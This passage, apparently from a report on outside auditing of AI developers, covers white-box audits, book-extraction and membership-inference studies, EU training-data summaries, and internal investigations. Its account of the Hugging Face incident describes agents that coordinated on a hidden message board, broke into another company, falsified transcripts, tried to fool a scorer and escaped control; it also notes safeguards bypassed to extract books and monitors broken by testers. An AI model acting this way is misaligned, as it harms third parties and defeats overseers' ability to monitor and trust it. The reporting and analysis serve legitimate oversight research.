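These methods don't always work. Safety filters may block the neutral version of a dangerous question, and asking it could get her account suspended. A model might also conceal the same knowledge from every user. Comparing its replies would then reveal no contradiction, and she would have a much stronger reason to ask for access to activations or permission to fine-tune the model.

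The experiments have other limits. In the first two tasks, each model had only five inputs and 865 parameters (calculated from its published dimensions), so the results may not apply to models with billions of parameters. The third task used only four language models and one source of transcripts. Training the probes required many examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other auditing methods might do better with the same resources.

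They also tested only one benefit of white-box access, reading activations. They didn't test using gradients to search for dangerous prompts or fine-tuning a model to bring out hidden abilities, which are central to Casper and colleagues' case. The small gains from deeper layers in the lie-detection task are therefore not evidence that those techniques would add little.

Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules for audits specify access, data and computing capacity together for each purpose, instead of access alone. This is sensible because a regulator who grants access to activations but allows only ten queries may get a worse fairness audit than one who allows 10,000 ordinary queries. But regulators can't yet tell from the experiments what amounts to require. An audit using only the reply text, a small probe and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a minimum that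 works for one model could be too low for another.

### A search for a hidden objective

In the experiments above, the auditor knew what she was looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others tested a more open-ended search through a game in which four teams tried to discover a language model's hidden objective. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not. Goyal and colleagues cite this contrast in their discussion of access.

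The three successes show that auditors with deep access can uncover an objective they didn't know about in advance. We can infer less from the failure, because one team's result also depends on its skill, luck and choice of methods. A single failure would be unsurprising even if teams with API access had a 50 percent chance of success.

A more convincing test would randomly assign teams to different kinds of access and include some models with no hidden objective, to measure how often teams report one that isn't there. It would also need many more teams. If 80 percent of teams succeeded with deep access and 40 percent with an API, researchers would need about 23 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

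The three successful teams could both inspect the weights and read the training data, so comparing them with the API team doesn't show which kind of access made the difference.

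## Which questions require the training data?

The three successful teams in that game could read the model's training data, which outsiders can almost never do with a proprietary model. A scholar might want the data to find out whether a developer used a particular novel, or how much of its corpus (all its training text) came from one newspaper. She might also want to check whether the corpus contains people's private details or the questions from a test the model later passed, or whether something in it caused the model to flatter its users. With the corpus, she could settle the first question almost completely and get a long way toward answering the next three, but she would need further experiments to answer the last.

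### Getting a model to reproduce a book

A scholar who has the training corpus can search it for the text of a novel. If she searches the filtered version that the developer trained on, even finding nothing is good evidence that the novel wasn't there. Without the corpus, she can test whether the model will recite the novel.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this with four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get around their safeguards. They then measured how much of the book came back nearly word for word, counting only passages with at least 100 matching words:

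recall = words in matching passages / words in the book

For the first Harry Potter novel, recall was 95.8 percent with Claude, 76.8 percent with Gemini, 70.3 percent with Grok and 4 percent with GPT-4.1. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run $2.44. Most other attempts, across 13 books, recovered 10 percent or less. The researchers used different settings for each model, so they warn against using the figures to rank the models.

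A long match is strong evidence because chance can't plausibly explain it. Suppose a model not trained on the novel could predict each next word correctly half the time. Its chance of predicting 100 words in a row correctly would be 0.5^100, or about 1 in 10^30. Even if it were right 90 percent of the time, the chance would be about 1 in 38,000. A five-word match is much weaker evidence, since at 50 percent per word it would happen about once in 32 tries.

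A match doesn't show where the developer got the text. The developer may have bought the book, downloaded a pirated copy or collected long quotations from websites. For most books, Ahmed and colleagues therefore claim only that the training data contained the passages they recovered, not the whole book.

Failure to recover a book is much weaker evidence. The researchers recovered none of a control novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. They also recovered none of *The Duchess War* from any of the models, although this 2012 novel was in Books3, a widely copied collection of pirated books. The two results were the same, even though a developer could easily have trained on the second novel and almost certainly didn't train on the first. Refusals also hide what a model has memorized. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, but the researchers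 recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals.

### What fine-tuning brought back

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text that it normally wouldn't. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then tested them with summaries from 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. None of these books were in the fine-tuning data. The researchers didn't need special access, because anyone with a paid account could fine-tune GPT-4o and Gemini through the companies' services.

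Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7 percent of each book, and its longest match was 26 words. After the researchers fine-tuned the three models on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced an average of 49 percent of books by other authors. GPT-4o reproduced 92 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

These percentages are much less impressive than Ahmed and colleagues' because they include every match of five words or more, collected over 100 attempts per passage. About 77 percent of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words, and less than 6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. These longer runs covered very roughly 3 percent of a typical book, but 69 percent of *Coraline*.

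The controls make it unlikely that fine-tuning simply taught the models to write in a novelist's style. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the original training data, brought back about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories brought back almost no long passages. With the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, the researchers could also compare stages of training. The base model reproduced up to 92 percent of a book, by the same generous measure. The version trained to follow instructions reproduced 10 to 25 percent before fine-tuning and 50 to 80 percent after. A scholar who tested only the instruction-trained version, without fine-tuning it, would have badly underestimated what the model had memorised.

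Developers have taken a different position in public. In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar claim. Developers also argue that training is fair use, an American defence to copyright infringement, and that their safeguards block verbatim copying. In two 2025 American cases against Anthropic and Meta, the courts found that training could be fair use, but the authors who sued hadn't shown that the models reproduced substantial parts of their books. A German court ruled against OpenAI, finding that text memorised in a model and text it outputs can both be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote.

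The new studies undermine the claim that models contain no copies more than they undermine the safeguards defence. The effort researchers needed to recover a book is irrelevant to whether the developer used it, but it matters a great deal in judging whether the model harms the book's sales, because few readers will fine-tune a model to avoid buying a novel.

### Guessing from a model's confidence

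Most texts in a corpus never come back word for word. For these, a scholar can try membership inference, which guesses whether an item was in the training set from how the model responds to it. A simple version measures how well the model predicts the text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_n) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token when predicting it, and so on for all n tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and at 0.25 it is about 1.39. A low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text.

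Low loss on a text may mean only that the text is easy to predict, like a routine weather report, and not that the model was trained on it. The scholar therefore needs similar texts that the developer can't have used, to see what loss is normal. Articles published after the model's training ended mention new people and events, which makes them harder to predict, so the test might detect an article's date instead of its use in training. A newspaper's unpublished drafts from the same years as the tested articles would be a better comparison.

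Copied text also causes errors. If a hundred websites copied a newspaper article, the model may predict it well even though the developer never collected the newspaper's own page. And when a text appears only once among trillions of training tokens, its effect on the model may be too small to detect, so tests for whether a text was in a large language model's training data have often done little better than guessing.

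A weak test can still be useful for a large collection. Suppose it flags 10 percent of the articles that a developer used and 5 percent of those it didn't. If she starts with even odds that an article was used, a flag raises the probability to only 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or two in three, which is too low to support an accusation about that article. But if she tests 1,000 of the newspaper's articles and the test flags 100, when she would expect 50 if the developer had used none, the excess is about seven standard errors. If her comparison articles are sound, she could conclude that the developer probably used some of the newspaper's articles, but she couldn't say which ones.

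Because the calculation needs word probabilities, it is easier to run on an open-weight model with secret training data than on a proprietary one.

### Shares, private details and leaked tests

An outsider has few good ways to find out how much of a corpus came from one source. The amount of text a model can reproduce is a poor guide, because it depends on how often the text appeared. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's popularity and how much of it the models reproduced.

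A scholar who has the corpus but only counts its words can misjudge how much of the training came from each source. Suppose an encyclopaedia supplies 5 billion tokens of a 10-trillion-token corpus, or 0.05 percent. If the developer trains on the encyclopaedia four times and on everything else once, the encyclopaedia makes up about 0.2 percent of the tokens used in training. To calculate that share, she would need the training schedule as well as the files.

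Personal data in the corpus is hard to find from outside for a different reason. A model that gives a private person's address may have looked it up on the web or made it up. If the model recites a long, unusual passage about her with web search off, that is good evidence that the passage was in the training data. But models memorise repeated text most readily, and a private person may appear in the corpus only once, so this test is least likely to work for the people whose privacy matters most. A scholar with access to the corpus could search it for names, telephone numbers and email addresses, but would miss people who are described but not named. Access would also expose the same private details to the scholar.

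Leaked test questions are easier to detect. A scholar who has the corpus can search it for the questions, although an exact search would miss translations and paraphrases. If she doesn't have it, she can write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of 1,000 published questions correctly and 80 percent of 1,000 new ones. The new questions may be harder, so she gives both sets to an older model whose training ended before anyone published the test. The older model scores 60 percent on the published questions and 58 percent on the new ones. Difficulty therefore seems to explain only 2 of the 10 percentage points, leaving 8 unexplained, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 13. A leak is a likely explanation, but the newer model may instead have been trained on similar questions.

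A scholar who writes new questions for a secret test should be careful where she tries them out. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' settings. If she tries the questions there without opting out, they could end up in the next model's training data.

### What a fully open corpus allows

Researchers who study a fully open model can search its training data directly. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes the fully open OLMo models, released a tool in 2025 that matches phrases in the models' replies to documents in their training data. With this access, a scholar can check whether a reply copies a source and how many times the source appears in the data.

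Liu and colleagues investigated the proprietary models by searching the training corpora of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 for the 50 longest passages that their fine-tuned models had reproduced from each book. The two corpora come from web crawls and hold more than 8 trillion tokens in total. About 90 percent of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match. They also found that 80 of their 81 books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, a large pirate library. They call this strong circumstantial evidence that some developers trained on complete pirated copies.

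The evidence seems weaker than that. When the researchers ignored capitalization and punctuation, only about 13 percent of the longest passages were missing, so most were on the open web in some form. Library Genesis is also so large that it would probably hold nearly all of these well-known books even if no developer had used it. Some developers have also obtained books in other ways. Liu and colleagues mention that Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books. The long passages make it likely that the models learned from more than scattered quotations, but they can't show which copies the developers used.

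The same search would have been much more informative about OLMo's replies, because a match would point to a document OLMo was trained on. For a proprietary model, a match shows only that the text was available. Memorisation rates measured on an open model may not apply to a proprietary one either, since they depend on the model's size and on how often its developer repeated or removed copies of a text.

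### Did the data cause the behaviour?

Suppose a scholar reads the training data and finds thousands of examples that reward agreement with the user. Those examples could plausibly have caused the model's sycophancy, but many other parts of the data could also have contributed. To test the explanation, someone has to retrain the model without those examples and see whether it flatters users less. In the hidden-objective game that Goyal and colleagues cite, the organisers knew the cause because they had planted the objective themselves, but nobody may know what caused a commercial model's behaviour.

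Outsiders can run such experiments on the last stage of training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on either Woolf's novels or machine-written stories, and only the novels made the models reproduce long passages. The comparison supports a causal claim about the fine-tuning data, even though the original corpora remained secret. Repeating it for the original training would mean training a large model twice, which is far beyond an academic budget. Scholars can train small open models from scratch instead, but the effect may differ in a model a hundred times larger. To run the experiment on a particular proprietary model, they would need both the company's data and its help with retraining.

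### Europe's public summaries

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train any general-purpose model they release in the EU, including open-weight models. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released earlier. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra shows how little a developer may write in response.

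| The template asks for | OpenAI's answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| The amount of text, in one of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| The names of large public datasets | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with no version |
| The top 10 percent of scraped domain names, by amount of content | Types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, but no domain names |
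| Whether the developer licensed data from rightsholders | "Other", with a note about partnerships |
| Whether it used data from its users | No for conversations with the model itself; yes for products such as ChatGPT and Codex |

The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest corpus in it could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Companies don't have to give the exact mix of sources or list individual works in the template, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. A novelist therefore can't use a summary to find out whether a developer used her book, even if the developer completes the whole template. The list of domains would be more useful, since a newspaper could look for its website there. For domains outside the top 10 percent, the Commission only recommends that companies voluntarily answer rightsholders' requests.

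A careful reader can still find oddities in a summary. The template counts a public dataset as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type, such as images. OpenAI reports using public image, audio and video datasets but names no large ones. If that is accurate, OpenAI must have used at least 34 public datasets of each type, none above 3 percent. That is possible, but a regulator could reasonably ask about it.

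Leading developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) that OpenAI and Google had released only very brief descriptions. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz assessed the five summaries they had found by March. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, while Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The success of small open developers suggests that writing a summary isn't especially burdensome, though developers that have already released their data have little left to hide.

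Companies began to publish summaries of their training content as the Commission's enforcement powers approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before those powers took effect, although the model had been public since at least June. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. AIAL found that no provider had named the websites it crawled and that most of those using Common Crawl didn't give the version, so outsiders couldn't look up which pages were in it.

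AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. It also includes 46 models that AIAL thinks should have a summary but don't. The number of missing summaries is uncertain because the Commission lets one summary cover several models with the same content. OpenAI's summaries get a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while most of Anthropic's get a C and a D+. Apertus gets an A and an A+. These grades measure how well a company filled in the form, since AIAL can't compare the answers with the data.

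The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August (on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Mondaq reports that some of the requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Companies that don't publish a summary can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But the AI Office doesn't check whether a developer used a particular work, so even strict enforcement would leave that question to rightsholders and the courts.

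### What litigants can inspect

On 5 January 2026 Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in a case that combines 16 copyright lawsuits. OpenAI had wanted to hand over only the conversations that mentioned the plaintiffs' works, according to IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies*. Unlike the extraction studies, these conversations can show how often ChatGPT reproduces articles for ordinary users. But they aren't training data, so they don't directly show what OpenAI trained on.

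Litigants have also inspected training data itself. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of authors who were suing it examine data at its San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and couldn't copy the data. Under such terms, a plaintiff's expert can search for particular books, but an academic serving as that expert generally can't publish her findings or let a colleague check them. Settlements also limit what becomes public. Anthropic, for example, settled a suit by authors after the judge found that training on their books was fair use but refused to dismiss their claims over pirated copies.

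## What can be learned only from inside a company?

Weights and training data are evidence about a model, but to study a company's conduct, researchers need other evidence, such as logs, internal messages, test results and the memories of staff. A plaintiff's expert could read OpenAI's entire training corpus without learning who approved a model's release or what warnings they had seen.

Some of that conduct takes place before the public can use a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. A scholar with a paid account can't test a model that only employees can use, and testing it after release won't tell her what employees had allowed it to do. Outsiders also can't see how well a company monitors its internal agents, even if its safety policy promises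 that it will. According to METR's *Updates*, testers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. An earlier exercise at Anthropic had also found several.

### What outsiders knew about the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its servers on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were involved. By the end of the month, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its own account (Fortune, 2026). On 5 August, OpenAI told a security conference that the agents had used a secret message board (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

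Outsiders already knew a good deal about the Hugging Face break-in, including that the agents had worked together, but they had a poor idea of its scale and motive. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported an earlier assumption that one or two agents were responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that the agents had been trying to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test.

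On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answers seven questions that the investigators had settled with the company beforehand: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated, and whether the test they were taking had contributed.

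The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free credit for OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but had to request data instead of searching the company's systems themselves. They couldn't query the unreleased model that powered about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had barred its own researchers from using that model too.

Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach. OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but those advisers were working for the company.

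### Three visits

OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice because they kept finding gaps in the data. The data were mainly message-board entries and transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message-board entries | Share of relevant activity in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Unknown at the time |
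| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | 1.2 million | About 30 percent, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A bit over 90 percent |

The investigators estimated themselves how much was missing. They drew messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. In the final set they traced 99 out of 100 messages to an agent, and concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity. That conclusion is slightly too strong for a sample of 100, because even with only one miss, about 5 percent of messages could still have come from agents they never saw.

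The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the last visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a project phase, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had based their report on the original two days, they would probably have missed both.

### What the agents wanted

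The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. One agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for others in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

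Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Much of their later work went into trying to fool this scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

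Hugging Face's server logs could show which files the agents took, but not why they wanted them. The motive matters for prevention. If the agents had been after solutions, a developer might respond by guarding the solutions better, but these agents already had the flags when they attacked another company.

At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked results of commands. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, but they acknowledge that they might have missed a more careful one. Because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered the other 5 percent of the agents. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

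### What OpenAI's staff knew

The seven questions are about the agents, not the people who ran them. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's own decisions comes from a technical report that OpenAI published the same day. According to that report, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May, six weeks before the events that led to the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage, and OpenAI then took the compromised system offline and tightened its controls. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again the next day.

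OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages at the time. The company's admissions are fairly credible because they are embarrassing, but its explanation is less so because it is more convenient. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and their scope didn't include checking it. To find out whether staff followed their own procedures on 27 June, a scholar would need the alert, the responders' notes and the rules in force that day.

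The agreement also excluded the security of OpenAI's systems, the quality of its response, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked why nobody was investigating the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after the period under review. OpenAI later told California that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times, which is some evidence of a wider pattern.

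OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, which paraphrases others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators stated that, apart from the removals noted in their text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings, but admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing.

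### How fast is Anthropic developing AI?

The investigators at OpenAI reconstructed a single event. In a report published on 5 November 2026, METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which is less definite than a single event.

Outsiders had already tried to estimate this from published scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, and Anthropic had released figures from its own version of the index. *Over eight months of progress in two* analyzed these figures up to Claude Mythos Preview. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth had risen from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or more than fourfold. With so few models, an outsider couldn't tell a lasting acceleration from one unusually good release.

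METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and had data on training and computing power and interviews with staff (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). It could also include models the public had never seen, three of which Anthropic had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

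METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change in the trend. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

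The index covers well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months, but its view changed during the assessment and it wasn't confident.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. By comparison, METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers whose median estimate of the change in the value of their work was 1.4- to 2-fold. Any scholar can run such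 a survey but would need a company's internal results to see whether faster workers had led to faster progress.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Even if Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before, AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called that figure very uncertain.

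The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. Call the old pace 1 and the new pace 2. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the company would have reached a pace of 1.2 without it:

speed-up from AI = 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.67

By this calculation, AI makes Anthropic's development about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the overall pace is instead 1.3 or 3, the ends of METR's range, the result is about 1.2 or 2.1.

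This helps explain why Anthropic's own statements had sounded more cautious. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company's August risk report said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. A September system card likewise reported no sustained doubling from AI. Both statements could be true even if the overall pace had doubled. But METR, which had also seen a private version of the August report, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

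The distinction matters for judging whether Anthropic is keeping its promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company says which safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators in the Hugging Face case, read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Anyone can read the policy and argue about what the threshold means, but judging whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on the company's internal estimates.

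METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public now had to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a post on X, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions and that he agreed with many of them. He thought AI was accelerating the company's research but found the size of the effect hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood relative to its own policy.

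McCandlish's argument is a good reason to withhold research methods but a weaker reason to withhold estimates of the acceleration, because a rival would learn little from knowing that the pace had risen 1.8-fold instead of twofold. Yet METR said the redactions also limited how much detail it could give about those estimates. McCandlish described the project as separate from Anthropic's planned embedded evaluators, whose freedom to publish was still under discussion in October, according to Reuters.

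### Records of how people use AI

Developers also hold the most complete records of how the public uses their products. Yet Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' own safety research mostly concerns the period before release. The 1,178 papers in their 2025 study were drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Companies were paying less attention to problems in deployed models, such as bias, and there were large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more access to deployment data, since universities can't easily study these problems without it.

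Companies publish some totals. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. An outside survey couldn't easily produce this figure, but its accuracy depends on how well OpenAI's detector works. If the detector caught 80 percent of real cases and never flagged anyone wrongly, the true share would be about 0.19 percent. If it also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users, the true share would be about 0.06 percent. To find out which estimate is closer, a scholar would need a sample of conversations that people had checked by hand, including some that the detector hadn't flagged.

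Users can also donate their conversations. WildChat, a dataset that academics released in 2024, contains about a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free use of OpenAI's models. Scholars can read the full text of donated conversations and see whether the model flattered the user or gave dangerous advice. They can also ask donors what happened next, if the donors gave consent and contact details.

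But people choose whether to donate, and they may behave differently when they know researchers will read what they write. Suppose 5 percent of users ask a chatbot about their relationships, and those users are half as likely as others to donate. They would make up about 2.6 percent of donors, and collecting ten times as many donations wouldn't correct the error. The 20 million conversations that a judge ordered OpenAI to produce in the copyright litigation largely avoid this problem, but scholars outside the case can't read them.

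Neither company totals nor donated conversations show whether a chatbot caused what happened to its user. Someone may have been in crisis before opening ChatGPT, and a conversation that looks alarming may have helped them. The totals and conversations also don't show what the company did with its figures. A scholar who wanted to know whether managers had seen a rise in distressed users and postponed a fix would need the managers' reports and messages as well as the conversations.

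### What a reader can check

When the underlying records stay secret, a reader can still compare accounts from different sources. Wijk and colleagues report that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI reports 14. The two figures may count different things, but a reader can't settle this without the transcript. The end of the attack is more certain, because Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July and the transcripts that OpenAI supplied match that date. The victim's records are a useful check on the attacker's, although OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's report.

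A reviewer's comments on the redactions also help readers. METR and Redwood said that OpenAI had left the important evidence in place or had let them note its absence, while METR said that Anthropic had not. Readers can therefore put more weight on the published evidence in OpenAI's case. In a 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on what the company had removed. Readers can learn from such comments what kind of material is missing, but they still have to trust the reviewer's opinion of it.

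They have some grounds for that trust, since METR doesn't always endorse what companies show it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. It criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other things. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so an ordinary reader would have struggled to make the same criticisms in detail.

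If Anthropic releases the models that METR saw in October, outsiders can run their own benchmarks and check whether the results fit a doubled pace. Even then, the share that METR attributes to AI will still be an estimate, because nobody can rerun the year without AI.

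## How do the terms of access affect independence and usefulness?

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace depends partly on judgments that outsiders can't check, so readers need to know the terms on which METR did the work. A company that gives researchers access usually chooses them and decides what they may study and publish. It may also pay them, and it can decline to invite them back. These powers can influence which questions researchers ask and which answers the public gets to read, though they don't make any particular finding wrong.

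### The 2020 election studies

Social scientists faced the same problem in 2020, when Meta, then called Facebook, let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team. The academics planned the studies with Meta's researchers and registered their analyses in advance. Meta paid for the data collection but not for the academics' time, and only its staff handled the raw user data. The lead academics had the final say over the papers, and Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds.

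Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project as an independent observer. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model, partly because Meta had influenced the agenda.

The academics' control over their text also didn't protect them from a change in what they were studying. In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order for three months while others kept the usual algorithmic feed. The researchers found that the chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources. In 2024 a group led by Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst pointed out, also in *Science*, that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm during the experiment. The changes reduced the share of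 untrustworthy news, so the algorithmic feed may have looked better than it normally was.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to some of its systems, records and staff, would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time.

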